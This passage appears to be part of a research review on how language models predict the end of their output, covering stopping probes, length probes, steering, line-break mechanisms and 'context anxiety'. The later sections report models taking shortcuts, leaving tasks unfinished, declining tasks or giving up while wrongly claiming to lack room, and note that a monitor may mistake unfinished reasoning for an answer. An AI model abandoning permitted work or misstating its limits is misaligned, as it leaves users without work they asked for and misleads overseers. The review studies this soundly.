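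### Whether the answer is correct

Song and colleagues estimated how much overthinking lowers accuracy by inserting the end-of-thinking token at every sentence boundary and counting a problem as solved if any of the resulting answers was correct. On four mathematics benchmarks, this raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average accuracy from 86.0% to 94.4% and cut thinking tokens by 54%. The perfect stopping point in *TERMINATOR* could not raise accuracy, because it keeps the answer the model would have given without stopping early.

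The gain is an upper limit because choosing the best stopping point requires the answer key. It also counts lucky answers. If each forced answer had an independent 1% chance of being right, 200 of them would include at least one correct answer 87% of the time. In practice, answers from the same run are not independent, but a single correct one still does not show that the model had solved the problem.

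In *LYNX*, Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025) force the model to answer whenever it writes "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively", and check the answer against the answer key. They train a probe to predict whether the answer is correct from the hidden states at those words. The user chooses a confidence level, and a higher level makes early stops rarer.

The results differ widely between models. When stopped at 95% confidence, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 68.0% to 76.2% on MATH-500 and used 35.5% fewer tokens. Some of this gain may come from runs that would otherwise have hit the length limit. In one example, the model repeated itself until it reached the limit when run without the probe, but gave the correct answer when the probe stopped it after 2,543 tokens. On the 2024 AIME, the accuracy of QwQ-32B, a larger Qwen model, fell from 70.0% to 63.3% when stopped at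 95% confidence and to 50.0% at 80%.

Akgül and colleagues say that a 95% confidence level guarantees a correct answer in at least 95% of early stops, but the formula they print does not provide this guarantee. It sets the threshold using only calibration points where stopping would have given a correct answer. This fixes the share of such points that the method accepts, without limiting how many points it accepts where stopping would give a wrong answer. Suppose stopping would give a correct answer at 100 of 1,000 possible points, and the probe accepts 95 of those and 45 of the other 900. Only 95 of the 140 stops, or 68%, would then give a correct answer.

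### Reasoning that continues after a forced end

All these methods assume that an inserted end-of-thinking token ends the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues reported in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (September 2026) that it often does not. The model may keep reasoning in the part of the output meant for the answer, then emit an end-of-thinking token of its own.

The tests covered four models, five benchmarks and two older stopping methods. One method, DEER, prompts the model for a trial answer when it writes "Wait" and stops the reasoning if the model gives that answer a high enough probability. With DEER, a second end-of-thinking token appeared in about 1% of Qwen3-14B's outputs, 2% for a small DeepSeek model, 16% for a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters and 34% for QwQ-32B. It never appeared when the models ended their reasoning on their own.

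The text before the second end-of-thinking token looks like the missing reasoning. In the affected AIME runs of the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model under DEER, this text contained a median of 22 uses of "Wait", while the text after the token contained none. The text before the token was also longer when the early stop had removed more reasoning. In one test, the second token appeared in about 40% of the runs that had lost at least 90% of their reasoning.

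Longer answers can cancel most of the apparent savings from shorter reasoning. DEER cut QwQ-32B's average reasoning from 4,868 tokens to 2,707, a 44% reduction, but the model's answers grew from 636 tokens to 2,282, so total output shrank by only 9%. ThinkBrake's reported savings could have the same problem because they count only the tokens in the marked reasoning phase, but Koh and colleagues did not test it.

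To find a cause, they increased the attention that later tokens give to the inserted token. In the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this cut the rate of second tokens under DEER from 16.3% to 3.8%. But it also reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8% among the MATH-500 runs that had originally continued reasoning. The extra reasoning had been making up for stops that came too early. Forbidding the second token also made answers longer and less accurate, so the absence of a second token does not show that the reasoning has ended.

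An end-of-thinking token that the model emits itself is good evidence that it has moved on to its answer. An inserted token doesn't provide that evidence, so a monitor that treats everything after it as the answer may mistake unfinished reasoning for the answer. Adding a phrase that announced the answer just before the inserted token cut the rate of this problem from 16.3% to 0.1%. The "Final answer:" that Wang and colleagues insert serves a similar purpose.

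### Signals before any reasoning

Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, examine whether such signals work before a model has reasoned. They give the model a ready-made reasoning section, either empty or with a sentence saying that the thinking is finished, and close it with the end-of-thinking token. They then use a stopping method to decide whether the model should answer at once or reason normally. This is harder than deciding whether to stop partway through reasoning, because the ready-made section contains nothing about the question.

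When a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters skipped reasoning on every question, its accuracy fell from 93.0% to 78.0% on MATH-500 and from 47.5% to 19.2% on GPQA. A useful signal would let the model skip reasoning only on questions it could already answer.

Asking the model to state its confidence worked badly. It skipped reasoning on 76.8% of the MATH-500 questions, and accuracy fell to 82.6%. DEER's measure, the probability of a trial answer, kept accuracy at 93.2% but skipped reasoning on only 8.4% of the questions and saved 4.6% of the tokens. The entropy of a trial answer did better on GPQA, saving about 21% of the tokens with 48.0% accuracy. Across models and benchmarks, Tan and colleagues found that signals from inside the model usually worked better than prompts but were unstable. They conclude that existing methods cannot reliably decide when to skip reasoning with so little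 information.

The largest model they tested, with 32 billion parameters, hardly shortened its output when told to skip reasoning. It averaged 3,550 tokens on MATH-500, compared with 3,462 when it reasoned normally, and on the 2025 AIME it used 25% more. It most likely reasoned in its answer instead, as Koh and colleagues later observed in other models, so its results are weak evidence about whether these signals can identify questions that need no reasoning.

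## What hidden states reveal about remaining length

A stopping probability applies only to the next token. In the middle of a sentence it is close to zero whether the reply has ten tokens left or a thousand, so it doesn't show how much of the reply remains. To estimate that, several research teams have trained probes on models' hidden states to predict the number of tokens left.

A model's hidden states may not contain information about how much text remains. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* that if a model can determine when to emit its stop token, its internal states must contain signals about the eventual length. But a model only needs to recognize an ending when it reaches one. Suppose a model stops with a probability of 1% at every step, whatever it has written. Its outputs would average 100 tokens, but nothing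 in its hidden states could indicate whether a particular output will end after 10 tokens or 300. Only measurement can establish whether real models' hidden states contain more information about length than this.

### A linear probe for remaining length

The most detailed measurement comes from *How Much is Left?*, which Mohamed Amine Merzouk and colleagues at the Quebec AI institute Mila and the nonprofit LawZero published in July 2026. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B, three openly available chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. Five of their seven datasets contain ordinary questions, from trivia and school arithmetic to problems that need long reasoning. The other two contain synthetic prompts that tell the model to count up to, or down from, a number no larger than 300, so the prompt fixes the length of the output.

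The probes are linear, so each prediction is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. A probe this simple can compute little itself, so its predictions can be accurate only if the information is already easy to read from the hidden state. One probe predicts the total length of the reply from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Another predicts how many tokens remain from the hidden state after each token of the reply.

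Merzouk and colleagues compared the probes with two baselines. The constant-median baseline always predicts the dataset's median, the single guess that minimizes average absolute error. The countdown baseline takes the prediction made at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token written. A probe that beats the constant has some information about length. If it also beats the countdown, the hidden states gained information about length while the model was writing.

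The table gives the average errors for Llama-3.1-8B, in tokens.

| Dataset | Before the reply: constant | Before the reply: probe | During the reply: constant | During the reply: countdown | During the reply: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 150 | 30 | 118 | 30 | 34 |
| Counting down | 150 | 5 | 118 | 5 | 4 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 59 | 42 | 70 | 44 | 37 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 166 | 115 | 151 | 123 | 110 |
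| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 204 | 117 | 172 | 123 | 124 |
| OpenThoughts (long reasoning) | 212 | 142 | 188 | 129 | 131 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 58 | 44 | 61 | 61 | 50 |

Before the reply, the probe was more accurate than the constant guess for every model and dataset tested. On the ordinary questions, its error was between 57% and 88% of the constant guess's. During the reply, the probe was still more accurate than the constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. Its error was more than one token lower than the countdown's in only 13 of them, and more than one token higher in five. Reading the later hidden states helped most clearly on trivia, where Llama's countdown was no better than a constant guess.

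Random sampling keeps the error of any predictor that sees only the prompt well above zero. To measure this randomness on GSM8K, Merzouk and colleagues generated ten new replies to each prompt and used the median length of nine to predict the tenth. The average error was 35 tokens, compared with 42 for the probe and 59 for a constant guess. The probe therefore closed about 69% of the gap between the constant guess and the guess based on nine other replies.

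The control probe, trained on remaining counts shuffled within each reply, had an error of 67.6 tokens, compared with 34.5 for a normal probe trained in the same run and 70.2 for the constant. The normal probe must therefore be using differences between hidden states at different points in a reply, not just learning how long replies usually are.

### Surface features and transfer

Some of the information is available from the prompt alone. A regression that used only the length of a GSM8K prompt and the words in it had an error of 50.5 tokens. This was 8.2 tokens better than the constant, half of the probe's 16.4-token improvement. This makes sense because long word problems usually need long solutions. The other half could come from an estimate of the work ahead, or from subtler features of the question, such as its topic or difficulty, that correlate with longer answers.

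If hidden states contained a general estimate of remaining length, a probe trained on one dataset should also work on another. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat the constant in 29 of 44 tests on other datasets. Probes trained on the counting tasks beat it in only 2 of 28, both times when trained on counting up and tested on counting down. The test is demanding because the constant was the median of the new dataset, whose lengths the probe had never seen.

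The counting prompts tie output length to a single number, so a probe can succeed by finding any direction in the hidden states that tracks that number. That direction may be useless on other tasks. For Llama, the probe trained on counting up had an error of 229 tokens on exam questions, compared with 172 for a constant guess. Ordinary questions have no such shortcut, which probably explains why probes trained on them transfer better. Even so, the probe trained on long reasoning problems had an error of 108 tokens on GSM8K, where always guessing the median gave 70. An operator would need to recheck a length probe before relying on it for a different kind of task.

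### The jump at "Wait"

The probe that reads every token, unlike the countdown, can raise its estimate partway through a reply. Merzouk and colleagues tested whether the estimate rises when a model writes "Wait" and starts to reconsider. Llama never wrote "Wait" in 1,313 replies to GSM8K questions, so they used a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which wrote it 55 times in 1,287 replies.

The estimate of remaining length rose by an average of 72.8 tokens in a single step at "Wait". At similar positions in other replies, it fell by 0.7 tokens on average, close to the one-token drop of an accurate countdown. The estimate rose at 95% of occurrences of "Wait" and 48% of the comparison points.

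The jump may occur because the hidden state reflects a revised estimate of how much work is left, or simply because the probe has learned that a long passage tends to follow the word "Wait". The comparison points had similar positions and came from replies with similar overall errors, but they were words other than "Wait", so the test cannot separate these explanations. Comparing occurrences of "Wait" with each other would help. If the probe's estimate rose more where the model went on to write more, it would have to reflect something beyond the word itself.

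An example the researchers chose as an illustration suggests that the probe's estimate changes only after the model changes course. The model had just stated someone's age, and the probe estimated that 7 tokens remained when 805 did. Three tokens later the model wrote "Wait", and the estimate jumped to 277, still far below the true figure of 802. The reply had looked finished, and the earlier estimate gave no sign that the model was about to reject its answer. This case was unusually inaccurate, but 53 of the 55 occurrences were in the quarter of replies with the largest errors.

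### Only replies that ended naturally

Merzouk and colleagues capped every reply at 1,024 tokens and discarded those that reached the limit, because their full lengths were unknown. For Llama, this removed less than 0.5% of the GSM8K replies but about 15% of the MATH replies. On the long reasoning problems, it removed 37.5% of the replies meant for training the probe and 31% of those meant for testing it.

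The probe was trained only on uninterrupted replies, to predict the distance to their natural end, so it provides no evidence about whether a model expects to be interrupted. The researchers note that their results do not address whether a model can tell that it will overrun a limit.

Discarding these replies also teaches the probe to predict shorter lengths, much as discarding long texts teaches a model higher stopping probabilities. If a prompt leads to a 300-token reply half the time and a 2,000-token reply the other half, the probe learns to predict 300 tokens, which would mislead a user who wanted to know whether 1,024 tokens are enough.

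Survival analysis has methods for censored cases like these. A probe trained with these methods could use the fact that each cut-off reply would have run past 1,024 tokens, and could estimate the chance that a new reply will do the same. That would still be a forecast of length, and someone would have to compare it with a known limit to forecast an interruption. It would not cover a shutdown unrelated to length.

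### Other length probes

Most research on predicting length has a practical purpose, because a server that handles many requests at once wastes less computation if it groups replies of similar length. *OUTLETS* (2026) distinguishes static prediction, which happens once before the reply begins, from dynamic prediction, which updates the estimate as the model writes. Static prediction cannot account for how a particular reply turns out.

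The closest forerunner of the July 2026 study is *When Will the Tokens End?* by Piotrowski, Bystroński and colleagues (2025). They also predicted the number of remaining tokens from hidden states, but used more complex, nonlinear networks and a single dataset. Their best method more than halved the normalized error on short outputs. A more powerful predictor is useful for scheduling, but it can also do more of the computation itself, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that the model has already computed the length.

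Xie and colleagues combine the hidden states from the whole prompt, giving more weight to tokens after which the model was uncertain about what would come next. Before generation began, their predictions of response length for Qwen2.5-7B were off by an average of 103 tokens across three kinds of task, compared with 138 for the earlier method with the lowest average error. Updating the prediction during generation reduced the error on one of these tasks from 95 to 81 tokens.

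The same method predicted the lengths of replies from GPT-4 and Claude 2 with average errors of 87 and 68 tokens. Those models' hidden states are not public, so the predictor must have used the hidden states of another model that processed the prompts. Much of the information about reply length is therefore available from the prompt alone, without access to the model that writes the reply. Wang and colleagues likewise computed their entropy signal with a different model.

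Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, used a linear probe on the hidden state just before reasoning began to predict how many reasoning tokens a model would generate. On MATH, the predictions correlated with the actual numbers at 0.84 in one DeepSeek model, and above 0.8 in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Sheng and colleagues conclude that these models plan the length of their reasoning in advance.

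The correlation does not establish that conclusion. MATH contains problems at five levels of difficulty, and models write more on the harder ones, so a probe that detected only difficulty would also predict length fairly well. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for their results because they have not shown that a model uses the estimate.

### Steering the length

One way to go beyond prediction is steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden states while it writes. Merzouk and colleagues added the direction their probe had learned at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at every token, and tested different strengths on 1,319 GSM8K questions. The average reply was 227 tokens without steering. With steering at layer 24, the average grew steadily from 155 tokens with a strong push towards shorter output to 283 with an equally strong push towards longer output.

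The other two layers the researchers tried gave irregular results. At layer 8, a moderate push towards longer output made replies shorter, and at layer 16 the same push made 67% of replies reach the length limit. The researchers chose layer 24 and the range of strengths after seeing these results. They did not check whether the steered answers were still correct or whether a random vector of the same size would also have changed the length.

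Sheng and colleagues found their direction differently, by subtracting the average hidden state for the easiest MATH problems from the averages for harder ones. Subtracting this direction during generation shortened the reasoning and usually lowered accuracy, but did not change the length of the final answer. Adding a moderate amount of it raised the average score of a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on three mathematics benchmarks from 66.9% to 68.8%.

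The direction reportedly works by changing the score of the end-of-thinking token, which links the hidden state directly to a stopping probability. But the direction also separates hard problems from easy ones, so adding it may make the model process a problem as if it were harder. That could lower the probability of ending the reasoning without any separate estimate of length.

Strong steering can also lengthen an output just by making the model repeat itself. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), steering up to about half of the normalized scale rarely caused loops, and the smallest adjustments changed accuracy by only about 1%. Beyond a strength of about 0.8, the model repeated the same steps without making progress.

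### Information that a model may not use

A successful steering experiment shows that a direction in the hidden states can control length, but not that the model uses the information along that direction during normal generation. The signal might be a by-product of something else, such as the topic, and steering might affect the text by another route. To show that the model does use the signal, researchers would have to remove or replace the naturally occurring signal and find that the model stops at different places.

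Experiments on length control suggest that information can be easy to read from hidden states and still have little effect. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict how many tokens a model had already written while summarizing a sentence. In many models, the output of the second attention layer explained more than 95% of the variation in this count. A model needs the count to keep to a set length, but tracking it is different from forecasting how many tokens remain.

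In older Llama 2 models, multiplying a few of the most informative hidden units by a constant changed the length of the summaries the models wrote. In one example, a multiplier of −10 expanded a seven-word summary of a 22-word sentence to 19 words. Models with a newer attention design, such as Llama 3, showed little effect until they were trained further on summarization, even though probes could read the elapsed length from their hidden states almost as accurately as from those of Llama 2.

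Training a model to measure length does not by itself make it control length. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, first trained four models only to count the words in existing text. This hardly affected how closely the models kept to a requested length. On a length-control benchmark, one Llama model's score went from 40.9 to 40.7, and one Qwen model's from 46.0 to 46.8. The counting training helped once the models also received reinforcement learning that rewarded the right length. They then scored 3.9 points higher on average than models that received only the reinforcement learning.

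### A model that drafts every position at once

A diffusion language model can forecast the length of its reply without a probe. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026. The model revises all 256 positions on its canvas together, usually in 12 to 16 passes. Positions after the end of the reply contain a padding token, which serves as the end-of-sequence token. Each pass gives a probability of padding at every position.

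To turn these probabilities into a length, number the positions from zero and let *M* be the number of tokens in the finished reply. The reply fills positions 0 to *M* − 1, and everything from position *M* onwards is padding. Position *i* therefore contains padding exactly when *M* is no greater than *i*, so its padding probability is

*p*ᵢ = P(*M* ≤ *i*).

A series of probabilities like this is a cumulative distribution. Each position that contains text adds one token to the length, so the expected length is the sum of the probabilities that the positions contain text:

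expected length = (1 − *p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + …

The average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages, so the positions do not have to be independent. The table shows a canvas with six positions.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of padding | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Probability of text | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

The second row of probabilities adds up to 3.4 tokens. The increases in the first row give the chance of each length: 20% for two tokens, 30% for three, 40% for four and 10% for five. The average length, weighted by these chances, is also 3.4 tokens.

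The hazards can be calculated from the same numbers. There is an 80% chance that the reply has at least three tokens and a 30% chance that it has exactly three, so the hazard at that point is 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 0.375. Kobyzev and colleagues treated the stop-token probabilities of other diffusion models directly as hazards. Treating the probabilities here the same way would give an expected length of 3.24 instead of 3.4. The cumulative reading suits DiffusionGemma because its padding probabilities generally rise from one position to the next, as cumulative probabilities must.

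Engels and colleagues asked the model to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one pass, it gave padding a probability of nearly 100% at every position beyond 55, while still uncertain about many of the words. The finished reply had 50 tokens. When the researchers varied the number of sentences requested, the expected length after the first pass closely followed the final length, and two passes later it was almost exact.

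This forecast partly causes the outcome it predicts. Every pass receives the previous pass's predictions, so padding predicted in early passes helps determine where the reply will end. Engels and colleagues observed that the model sometimes locks in an early answer, especially when changing it would mean shifting the words that follow. The padding probabilities are therefore more like a draft than a prediction of something outside the model's control.

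The length test also used a single prompt that more or less specified the reply's length. A longer reply takes several canvases, which the model fills one after another. If the first canvas contains no padding, the formula gives 256 tokens whether the full reply will have 300 or 3,000. Like a stop token, padding marks only where a reply ends naturally.

### How a model predicts the end of a line

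Researchers have traced a model's internal estimate of remaining length for one kind of ending, the line break, and shown that the model uses it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. This is harder for a language model than for a person, because the model receives tokens and cannot see how wide a line is.

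In one of their examples, the lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line already has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which takes up ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight characters are left, so the line should break. The model reaches this prediction in four steps:

1. It adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break to get the current character count.
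2. It estimates the line width from earlier lines.
3. It compares the two to get the number of characters remaining.
4. It compares that number with the length of the word it is about to write, and predicts a line break if the word will not fit.

In the third step, certain attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens, focus on the previous line break when the character count is slightly below the line width. Different heads respond most strongly at different distances from the edge, so their combined output gives a precise estimate of the space left.

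Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the estimate inside the model. When they removed the part of the hidden state that carries the character count, the model's predictions got much worse when the next token was a line break but hardly changed otherwise. When they replaced the count, or the number of characters remaining, with the typical values for another position in the line, the probability of a line break changed accordingly. The studies of remaining reply length lack this kind of evidence.

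Their work also shows the limits of probes. A linear probe could predict the character count almost perfectly, but the model stores the count along a curve that twists through about six dimensions, rather than along a single straight direction. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinct and makes them easy to compare with the line width. The researchers first tried simple probes and made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent separately.

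An estimate that a model uses can still be wrong. In listings of code changes, the characters "@@" mark the start of a new section. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted them into the example about aluminum without changing the length of the line, some of the attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break attended to "@@" instead, and the predicted probability of a line break fell sharply. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols.

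T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same ability in openly available models. The Gemma 2 models predicted between 71% and 78% of line breaks correctly, while no GPT-2 model reached 20%. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters reached 64%, beating the much larger GPT-2-XL, so size was not decisive. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more, including how much formatted text they contain.

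The same results also show that a probe can find information that a model doesn't use well. A linear probe could read the position in the line slightly better from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters than from the one with 410 million, but the smaller model predicted only 36% of line breaks correctly, against 64% for the larger one.

A line break is easier to predict than the end of a reply. A document contains many lines of similar width, so the model has repeated examples of the limit before it has to predict the next break, whereas a reply ends only once. Line width, like a cap on reply length, is a limit that someone else imposed on the text. Models can learn to anticipate it because a line-break token marks each place where it took effect, while cut-off replies normally contain no such marker.

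## Whether models expect to be cut off

Stop tokens mark only natural ends, so a model that expects a cut-off must get that expectation from somewhere else. One possible source is the prompt. Software can tell a model how much more text it can handle, and the model can compare that with the work left to do. It should expect a cut-off when

tokens needed to finish > tokens left.

A model can misestimate how many tokens it needs or how many it has left. Suppose it needs 45,000 tokens and has 50,000 left. If it overestimates the work by 24%, it will wrongly predict that it needs 55,800 tokens and will run out. It will also wrongly predict that it will run out if it estimates the work correctly but puts the remaining tokens at 40,000.

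### Claude Sonnet 4.5 near its limit

In autumn 2025, the AI company Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Cognition saw the model summarize its work and make quicker decisions to finish as it approached the end of its context window. The model sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished even with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Cognition called this behavior "context anxiety", though the term need not imply any feeling.

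As a workaround, Cognition used a test version of the model with a million-token context window but capped each run at 200,000 tokens. The model then worked normally.

Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, a documentation page from the same period, explains what the switch changed. The software gave Sonnet 4.5 the size of its window at the start of a conversation and, after each tool call, the number of tokens remaining. The table applies this to a run that has used 150,000 tokens.

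| Setting | Tokens left, according to the software | Tokens actually left |
|---|---|---|
| Standard window of 200,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Million-token window, capped at 200,000 | 850,000 | 50,000 |

The usable room and the length of the text are the same in both rows. Only the perceived limit differs, so the workaround is evidence that the model hurried because of its perceived limit.

The evidence is informal, since Nolan's account doesn't give success rates or the number of runs. A model could also have learned to finish whenever the prompt shows that few tokens remain, without representing what happens when they run out. The underestimates are puzzling if the software gave the model the exact figure after every tool call. Anthropic's page says the company trained the model to use this information to keep working until the very end, so the hurry was the opposite of what the company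 intended.

### Later Claude models

In a post on building complete applications, Anthropic's engineers report the same behavior in Sonnet 4.5 and describe two remedies. Compaction replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, so the same agent can continue with more room. A reset starts a new agent with an empty context window and handover notes. Compaction alone was not enough for Sonnet 4.5, so the engineers used resets. If the model had responded only to the free space it actually had, compaction should have helped more than it did.

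The behavior largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, the next model they tried. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, reporting that the behavior was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". Unlike Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 received no automatic token counts. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, only Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ever did. The improvement could therefore come from better training, the lack of token counts, or both.

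The countdown affects the behavior of at least one later model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide to a 2026 model, says that in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarize and hand over, or trims its own work. This happens most often when the software shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. The guide advises developers to hide the countdown or, if they must show it, to tell the model it has plenty of room.

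Developers can now give many recent Claude models a token budget for a whole task, with a countdown of the tokens left. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a mistake that has the opposite effect to Cognition's workaround. Suppose an agent has used 30,000 of its 100,000 tokens. The server already subtracts those 30,000 when it reads the conversation history. If the developer's own program subtracts them too, the countdown shows 40,000 tokens left instead of 70,000, and Claude finishes earlier than the real budget requires.

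According to the same page, a budget far too small for the task, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, can lead Claude to decline the task, reduce its scope or stop with a partial result. A refusal at the start suggests that the model compares the size of the task with the stated budget, since there has been no long conversation to cause it.

However, a model that stops when the countdown is near zero may be following an instruction to economize rather than forecasting an interruption. The budget is advisory, and a separate setting enforces the limit on output. Anthropic says that Claude uses the countdown to pace itself and may exceed the budget to complete an action.

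### Context anxiety in a puzzle

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026), the first systematic study of context anxiety, defines it as worry about token limits in a model that has enough tokens for the task. The study tested six models from 2025 on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so its length is known in advance. The largest puzzle tested had twelve disks, which take at least 4,095 moves.

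A panel of language models searched each model's reasoning for statements that the task was too long or exceeded its capacity. The researchers counted a failure as anxiety-driven if the model gave up while claiming it lacked room, and as capability-driven if it attempted the puzzle and got it wrong.

| Model | Share of failures driven by anxiety |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
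| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model that prompted the term, has the second-lowest share. Sonnet 3.7 has the highest, although Anthropic's software never gave it a token count, so a model can claim to lack room without one.

Some of these claims may have been reasonable. Igbinedion and colleagues say that every puzzle fitted well within the models' output limits, typically 60,000 to 128,000 tokens. If each move takes ten tokens, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000. But a model that wrote all the moves in its reasoning and again in its answer would need about 82,000, which would exceed a 60,000-token limit.

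After each attempt, the researchers asked the model how many tokens the solution had required and compared its estimate with the actual number. Models overestimated by about 24% when they had expressed anxiety and underestimated by 19% when they had not. The paper concludes that overestimating the work leads models to give up. But the models gave these estimates after the attempt, so they are not the forecasts the models may have used when they decided to stop.

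After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in attempts with anxious statements. Correct answers with such statements were also 54% longer, by about 2,300 tokens. Igbinedion and colleagues attribute these differences to anxiety, but they did not vary the stated limit, and the anxious statements may instead result from attempts going badly. Such attempts get longer, and the model may then comment on their length. Failed attempts with anxiety used more tokens than failed attempts without it, which fits this explanation better than the paper's suggestion that anxious models quit before making a genuine attempt.

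The researchers also tried to remove the behavior by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, on correct reasoning that contained no anxious statements. They trained it on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on puzzles with odd numbers.

| Disks | Anxiety rate before | Anxiety rate after | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 2% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
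| 5 | 28% | 12% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| 7 | 63% | 34% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

Anxious statements became about half as common. A control model trained on correct reasoning that still included the anxious examples solved only 46.7% of the five-disk puzzles, so the filtering made a difference. But at seven disks, the number solved rose only from one to two out of 30. Most of the attempts that no longer contained anxious statements still failed. The untrained model may have correctly predicted that it would fail while misjudging its token limit.

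The training could also have removed the statements without changing any estimate behind them. The detector relies on what the model writes, and Igbinedion and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss less explicit ways of giving up.

### Tests with different budgets

*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA, November 2026) varied the budget directly, from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. It tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 on document research and machine learning tasks. The models could compact their own history whenever they chose, and an indicator showed how much of the budget they had used. The stated limit was the real one, unlike in Cognition's workaround.

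In the main version, the researchers told the models to consider compacting only once the context was 85% full. Without that instruction, some models compacted far earlier. Kimi K3's median first compaction moved from about 84% of a 128,000-token budget to 29%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's moved from 83% of a 256,000-token budget to 40%. Opus 5.5 almost never compacted with the instruction, but without it first compacted at a median of 16% of a 128,000-token budget. Removing the instruction affected GPT-6.1 Sol less.

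Devoto and colleagues call this context anxiety too, but it is weak evidence that the models expected to be cut off. The indicator showed plenty of room, and compaction lets an agent keep working. The researchers suggest that training is responsible, since Kimi K3's developers penalized overly long runs. The habit lowered Kimi's and DeepSeek's scores by about 8 points at budgets of 128,000 tokens and above, compared with letting the software compact automatically near the limit.

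Opus 5.5 responded to warnings more as if it expected to be cut off. At a budget of 64,000 tokens, the software warned each model when its context was nearly full. The other models mostly compacted and continued, whereas Opus usually gave its answer. It had a tool that would have let it continue but used it in only 4% of all tasks, so it may not have learned when the tool is useful. At small budgets, Opus scored lower when given this tool than when the software did the compacting.

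### Rival explanations

An expected cut-off is one possible cause of a hurried ending. Another is a habit learned from training on shorter contexts. If developers exclude cut-off runs from training, all the remaining runs finish within the limit, so the model may learn to wrap up at about that length. The model may also have learned to stop early because of length penalties, which make further work worthwhile only if it improves the result enough to outweigh the penalty.

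A long context may also make a model worse at its task. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) tested four openly available models on long searches and found that long contexts led to premature, uncertain answers. A model might therefore stop early because its context is long, regardless of what it had learned about limits or penalties.

Three changes to an otherwise identical run would help distinguish these explanations. The table shows when the model should finish under each explanation, assuming only one cause is at work.

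| Cause of the hurried ending | Raise only the stated limit | Add irrelevant text but keep the stated room the same | Make further work more valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cut-off | Later | No change | No change |
| Habit from shorter contexts | No change | Earlier | No change |
| Length penalty on the model's output | No change | No change | Later |
| Worse performance on long text | No change | Earlier | No change |

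Cognition's workaround is an informal version of the first test, and its result supports the idea that Sonnet 4.5 expected to be cut off. The second test cannot distinguish habit from worse performance. To tell them apart, researchers could insert short questions at the same points in the run. If the model still answered them well but hurried its main task, habit would be the better explanation.

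The first test also cannot distinguish an expected cut-off from a learned reaction to the countdown. Researchers could describe the limit in an unfamiliar way, such as a shutdown after a certain number of tool calls, and check whether the model still adjusts its work to fit the limit. They could also tell some copies of an agent that a successor will continue from their notes. A copy that expects a cut-off but knows it will be harmless has reason to write good notes and keep working, while one that only reacts to low numbers in the countdown would still rush to finish.

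Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends a prompt that resembles this second test. The prompt states that the software will compact the context automatically, so Claude can keep working indefinitely. But it also includes an instruction never to stop early, so a model that keeps working may be following that instruction rather than revising its expectation of being cut off. A proper test would give some copies of the model only the information and others only the instruction.

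None of this work measures whether models' predictions of cut-offs are calibrated. Researchers could test this by asking a model at several points for the probability that it will reach its limit before finishing, then comparing its answers with how often it does.

### Sensible stops and false reasons

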